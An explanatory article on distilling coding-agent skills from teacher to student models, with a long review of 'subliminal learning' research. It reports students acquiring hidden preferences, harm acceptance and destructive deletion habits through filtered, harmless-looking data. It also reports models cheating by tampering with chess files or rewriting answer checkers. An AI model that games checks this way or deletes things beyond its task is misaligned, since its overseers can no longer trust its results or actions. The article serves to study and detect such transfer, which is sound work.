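The shuffled data preserve how often the teacher uses each command but break the link between the command and the situation, so a gain from training on them comes from learning the format. The student's own successes add practice at choosing suitable actions but contain no knowledge from another agent. In this example, training on those successes accounts for 9 of the 15 points gained. The teacher's recordings add the other 6, but only 2 of those depend on having this teacher instead of the weaker one, and a difference that small could easily be noise.

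The last three rows should use the same issues, because otherwise the student's own successes would come mostly from easy ones. To measure the value of harder issues separately, the trainer can replace some of the shared issues with ones that only the teacher solved, keeping the total number of steps the same.

Another control is to change the tools or tasks after training. The tester might rename the commands, shorten the test output or switch to another programming language. The untrained student has to take the changed test too, because the change may make the work harder for both. If the trained student's lead falls from 15 points to 12, most of what it learned carries over. If the lead falls to 1, the student mainly learned the original tools.

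### Finding where the skill is stored

If a student coding agent rolls back a bad patch, the skill may lie in its model, its written notes or its harness. Luo and colleagues' protocols distinguish retention (what remains once the teacher is gone), causal contribution (how much each changed part affects the result) and deployed utility (how well the complete student performs on new tasks).

The test for retention depends on which part of the agent is being tested. For the model, the tester removes all training aids and compares the old and new weights using the same notes and harness. For a written skill, the tester checks that the instructions are correct and that the student retrieves the skill when it applies. For a harness rule, the tester triggers both a passing and a failing check to see what the rule does in each case.

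To measure causal contribution, the tester puts one part back to its original version and leaves the rest alone:

contribution = score of the full student − score with that part restored

Parts can depend on each other, in which case a single comparison misleads. Suppose training has produced a new library of written skills and a new rule for choosing among them:

| | Old selection rule | New selection rule |
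|---|---|---|
| Old skill library | 30% | 31% |
| New skill library | 32% | 45% |

The new library adds 14 points under the new rule and 2 under the old one. Luo and colleagues call this difference, here 12 points, the interaction between the library and the rule. Testing the library only with the old rule would have missed most of its benefit. The new library may also make the student's prompt longer, so another comparison should replace it with unrelated text of the same length.

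### Reading a claim of transfer

1. Look for all three scores. Without the untrained student's score, there is no way to tell what the training added, and without the teacher's, no way to tell how much was left to learn.
2. Check that the scores come from the same harness, task list, number of attempts and token limit. Be suspicious if the teacher's score comes from another organisation's report.
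3. Compare the gain with the variation between repeated runs. If the study ran each task once, treat a difference of one or two points as unproven.
4. Find out whether the test measures success or agreement with the teacher, and whether the student acted alone.
5. For a learning curve, see whether the ranking survives a different threshold or a longer run.
6. Add up what the teacher cost, including discarded recordings, and ask how many students or tasks will share that cost.
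7. For coding tasks, check whether the training data included the test repositories, whether the agent could reach later versions of the code, and whether anyone has audited the tests.
8. Look for a student that trained on an equal amount of its own successful work. If there is none, the gain may come from practice.
9. See what happens when the tools or projects change, and compare the untrained student under the same change.
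10. If the student's notes or harness changed as well as its model, look for a test that restores each part separately.

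## Checking what else the student has picked up

A student that passes every test of a skill may still have picked up habits from its teacher that nobody tested for and that have nothing to do with the task. It may also have learned to sound like the teacher without acquiring the teacher's knowledge.

### A preference hidden in numbers

In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues found that a language model can acquire another model's preference from text that never mentions it. They gave a teacher model a standing instruction to love a certain animal, then asked it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers. A program removed any answer that contained anything except numbers and separators. They then trained a student, a fresh copy of the same model without the instruction, on the remaining answers. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named the teacher's far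 more often than it had before training. The effect also occurred with code and written reasoning, and students acquired harmful tendencies from teachers that had them.

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, training each student on 10,000 number sequences. Before training, the model mentioned wolves in 8.9 per cent of its answers about favourite animals. After training on numbers from a teacher that favoured wolves, it mentioned them in up to 50.4 per cent of answers when Qwen's default prompt was used in both training and testing.

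### Why the starting point matters

A toy model with two adjustable weights, *a* and *b*, shows how this is possible. Both weights start at zero. The model's number output is *a* + *b*, and its liking for owls is *b*. Training the teacher to like owls raises its *b* to 0.10, which also raises its number output to 0.10. The student starts with both weights at zero and trains only to match the teacher's number output. Both weights affect that output equally, so training changes them equally. It stops when each is 0.05, which gives the student half the teacher's liking for owls.

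Suppose a different model computes its number output as *a* − *b*. It matches the teacher's number when *a* is 0.05 and *b* is −0.05, but ends up with a weaker preference for owls than before.

Cloud and colleagues proved a general version for a student and teacher that start from the same weights. If Δ is the teacher's small change in weights, and the matrix J describes how the outputs depend on the weights, a student that minimises squared error takes a first step proportional to JᵀJΔ. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

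Δ · (JᵀJΔ) = ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher, whatever the training text is about. The text does affect how far the student moves, because J depends on it.

The proof covers one small training step, but real training takes many. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) tests longer training on small handwritten-digit classifiers and attributes the transfer to gradient alignment that persists from step to step.

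Telling a teacher language model to love an animal shifts its internal activity in a fairly constant direction. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the student learns a similar shift, and that reversing it removed more than half of the acquired preference. A direction taken from the model OLMo made Qwen's number sequences harder to predict, which may explain why Cloud and colleagues saw no transfer between unrelated models.

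### How dependable the effect is

Nief and colleagues call the effect a fragile artefact of the training method. When they trained only a small set of weights added to the student, the effect was strongest if that set was medium-sized. It vanished when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the prompt. One student mentioned wolves in 97.9 per cent of its answers when the prompt identified it as ChatGPT, as in training, but in only 0.9 per cent when the prompt identified it as Qwen.

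Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did get transfer when they trained all the weights. They also found it between models with different starting points. They counted the runs in which a student gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than any comparison student had:

| Teacher and student | Share of runs above every comparison student | Median rise in those runs |
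|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different initial weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer through numbers was much stronger and more reliable when the teacher and student started from the same model, but it also happened between different models. With on-policy distillation, same-model pairs had no consistent advantage, and a preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Most of these experiments used very small models and simple preferences. The strongest transfer through numbers between different Pythia models often came after training long enough to harm the student's general command of language.

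According to *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026), a student can recover the teacher's direction from hundreds of examples if it trains on the teacher's probabilities. Training on plain text requires large data sets because each sampled word adds error. On-policy distillation, which several laboratories use to merge specialists, gives the student these probabilities.

Students can pick up skills as well as preferences. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, trained a teacher to count letters and had it answer unrelated questions. A student trained on those answers raised its letter-counting score from 27.3 to 44.1 per cent, while a student of the unmodified teacher stayed at 26.6. A student from a different model family did not improve.

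Dubiński and colleagues also made a teacher tamper with a chess game's files to cheat. Students trained on the teacher's number sequences and probabilities tried to cheat in 58.3 per cent of games, compared with 10.9 per cent before training. The researchers present these results as proof that such transfer can happen, and don't estimate how common it is in commercial training.

### Unsafe habits in harmless-looking recordings

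In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) gave a teacher agent a habit of deleting things by training it on 150 tasks that called for deletion. They then had it write plans for safe tasks, such as producing a report. A filter removed every plan that named a destructive tool or contained a word like "remove" or "wipe". The students trained on the remaining plans and were tested on ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, where they could either delete or do something reversible.

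| | Destructive choice in a one-step plan | Episodes that destroyed something when tools really ran |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained student | 1.2% | 6.4% |
| Student of a teacher with reversible habits | 6.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of the deleting teacher | 35.5% | 33.9% |

The middle row is a useful comparison because that teacher wrote plans in the same terse style. Some of the increase comes from learning to act immediately, which any teacher with this style would pass on, but most of it depends on the teacher's habit.

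The size of the effect is very uncertain. Three students that differed only in their random seed chose destruction in 59.8, 8.8 and 37.8 per cent of cases. When Dang and colleagues used a student from another model family, the average rose from 16.2 to 25.5 per cent, but one of the three students fell below the starting level. The training plans were only about ten words long, far shorter than a real coding trajectory. In a test with longer shell tasks, the unwanted habit, a command that opens a file to everyone, appeared in only 2 of 26 cases.

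A second language model screened 1,200 plans for hints of deletion and found only one more to remove, yet the student still picked up the habit. Dang and colleagues couldn't identify what carried it. The filter itself may be responsible, because it removed between 39 and 84 per cent of the deleting teacher's plans and so left an unusual selection of tasks. But the habit also passed between larger models, where the filter kept most of the plans.

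*Imprinting* (Tang and Yen, 2026) provides better evidence for transfer between model families. Tang and Yen trained two versions of Qwen3-32B on the same 22 scenarios, one to accept harm to people to achieve an objective and the other to avoid it. Both versions then answered ordinary science and reasoning questions, and Tang and Yen kept only the questions that every version could answer correctly. The answers contained no harmful requests or refusals. IBM's Granite-4.1-8B avoided harm in 51.5 per cent of test scenarios after learning from the version trained to avoid harm, and in 28.1 per cent after learning from the version trained to accept it.

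The other teacher would have chosen a different continuation for about 2 per cent of the words. Leaving these words out of the loss reduced Granite's gap from 23.5 to 9.5 points. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that a similar step removes most of the transfer in number sequences. Neither having a third model paraphrase the answers nor later safety training eliminated the gap. But the effect was weaker with teachers built from a Mistral model, and none of the teachers consistently changed how often students refused harmful requests.

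The problem also arises in on-policy distillation, where the student writes the text. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) trained teachers to give harmful responses, then used them to score what students wrote in reply to harmless prompts. The students' rate of harmful responses on the test prompts rose from 6.7 to 67.2 per cent. When the training prompts were mathematics problems, it reached only 24.5 per cent. Askin and colleagues conclude that the kind of misbehaviour passed on depends on the teacher and the amount depends on the data, which agrees with the one-step proof. Every student started from the same model as its teacher.

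The students became just as harmful when harmful student texts were discarded during training. Training data can therefore pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

A well-behaved teacher also influenced harmful students, bringing them almost back to the original model's level even without filtering. Askin and colleagues suggest that this was easier because the students had received extensive safety training before the researchers made them harmful.

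### Cheating that passes the tests

Sometimes the bad habit is visible in the recordings, but the filter selects for it. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle in one file and the program that checks the answer in another. A model could solve the puzzle or rewrite the checker to accept anything. OpenAI's o4-mini produced 16,000 attempts, sometimes cheating when it couldn't find a solution. Outcome filtering kept 15,599 attempts, and about 1.2 per cent of these (roughly 190) were cheats.

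Students that imitated these attempts almost never cheated at first, so a test straight after imitation would have missed the cheating that developed later. When the students were then trained with a reward for passing the check, some began cheating within 100 training steps. Qwen2.5-7B ended up cheating on more than 96 per cent of puzzles, although it had not learned to cheat from the same reward without the imitation stage.

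The habit also spread to ordinary programming problems. Among the same model's solutions that passed the visible tests, the share written to fit only those tests rose from 3 to 38 per cent, as judged by another language model.

Llama-3.1-8B hardly ever cheated after the same training, while two of the eight models learned to cheat from reward alone. The puzzles were also much simpler than real software work. A simple remedy is to remove the cheats before imitation, though this requires someone who can check the true answers. When Khalifa and colleagues did this, Qwen2.5-7B's cheating stayed near zero and it solved about 78 per cent of the puzzles honestly, more than with any other remedy they tried.

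### Manner without knowledge

Students can also learn less than they appear to, as happened in early attempts to copy ChatGPT. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) found that open models could learn ChatGPT's style, persona and way of following instructions, but fell short on factual accuracy, coding and problem solving. Paid human raters had trouble noticing the difference.

One would expect this from the behaviour-cloning loss. In 10,000 recorded answers, a confident tone appears 10,000 times, while a particular fact may appear once. The student therefore gets far more practice at sounding sure than at being right about anything outside the recordings.

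Coding agents can also copy how their teacher works. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with SWE-agent-LM-32B, a student trained on its trajectories. The student had adopted the teacher's whole range of actions. But its successful attempts shared 20.4 per cent of the teacher's patterns of tool use and its failed attempts shared 19.3 per cent, so resemblance to the teacher was almost no indication of whether the student had fixed the bug.

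Later work has weakened the 2023 conclusion, especially for multi-step skills. A trajectory or reasoning trace shows how the teacher reached its answer, which the final answer alone does not. Shen and colleagues' coding students, for example, made large gains on tests, not just in human impressions, as long as the recordings included the teacher's reasoning.

Tang and Yen's student models also improved at exam questions. Qwen2.5-7B gained about 20 percentage points on unseen questions in the subjects it had trained on, even when another model had reworded the teacher's answers. But most students' scores barely changed on GPQA-Diamond, a harder set of science questions. Imitation can therefore teach a way of working through a problem, or bring out one the student already had, but there is much weaker evidence that it supplies broad new knowledge.

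### Copying a teacher whose knowledge developers have suppressed

It can be useful for a student not to acquire all of its teacher's knowledge. Developers sometimes train a model to stop showing dangerous knowledge, which is called unlearning. The knowledge may still be in the weights, and if so, a little further training brings it back. A new student trained to copy only the suppressed model's outputs might never acquire it.

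*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) tested this on languages and arithmetic. The researchers used one of three methods to suppress part of what a model knew, then trained a student with random initial weights to copy that model. They then trained both models on the unwanted material to see how quickly each learned it, and did the same with a third model whose original training data had left that material out. The paper concludes that distillation makes unlearning more robust.

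The argument depends on the student starting from random weights, because a copy of the original model would already have the knowledge that the developers want to remove. However, a student that starts from random weights has to learn everything else again. In these experiments it needed as many training updates as the original model.

The safeguard also relies on the teacher passing on none of its suppressed knowledge. This is worth checking, because Tang and colleagues found transfer even between differently initialised models. If brief training restores the skill much faster in the student than in a model that never saw the subject, the student probably picked up some of the knowledge from the teacher.

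### Testing for what nobody meant to teach

Traits outside the task are easiest to see when the agent has a real choice. A coding agent that finds an old directory can delete it or ask, and one that can't fix a bug can admit it or edit the test. Testing should start with the teacher, because its habits suggest what to look for in the student. The search should also go beyond the teacher's own traits, because Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found that students sometimes develop a preference similar to the teacher's instead of the same one. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, teachers with about equally strong preferences passed them on to very different degrees.

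The student needs testing with both its training prompt and the prompt it will have in use, because the wolf preference in Nief and colleagues' study appeared or disappeared depending on a single line of the prompt. It needs testing again after any reinforcement learning. Rare habits take many trials to find. If a student wrongly deletes something in 1 per cent of cases, 300 independent trials still have about a 5 per cent chance of showing no wrongful deletions. A clean result for one student is also weak evidence about another trained on the same recordings, because Dang and colleagues' students varied so much.

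If a trait appears, a trainer can give the same recordings to a student from an unrelated base model. If the trait is absent over several runs, it probably passed to the first student because that student and the teacher shared a base model, and switching the student's base model may be enough. If the trait remains, the trainer needs a different teacher or different data. Training another student on the same tasks with an unmodified teacher helps to distinguish the trait from side effects of training.

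To test the student's knowledge separately from its manner, the tester can ask about facts that aren't in the recordings and check the answers against a key. Some of the questions should have no known answer, because a student that has copied only its teacher's confidence will answer those too.
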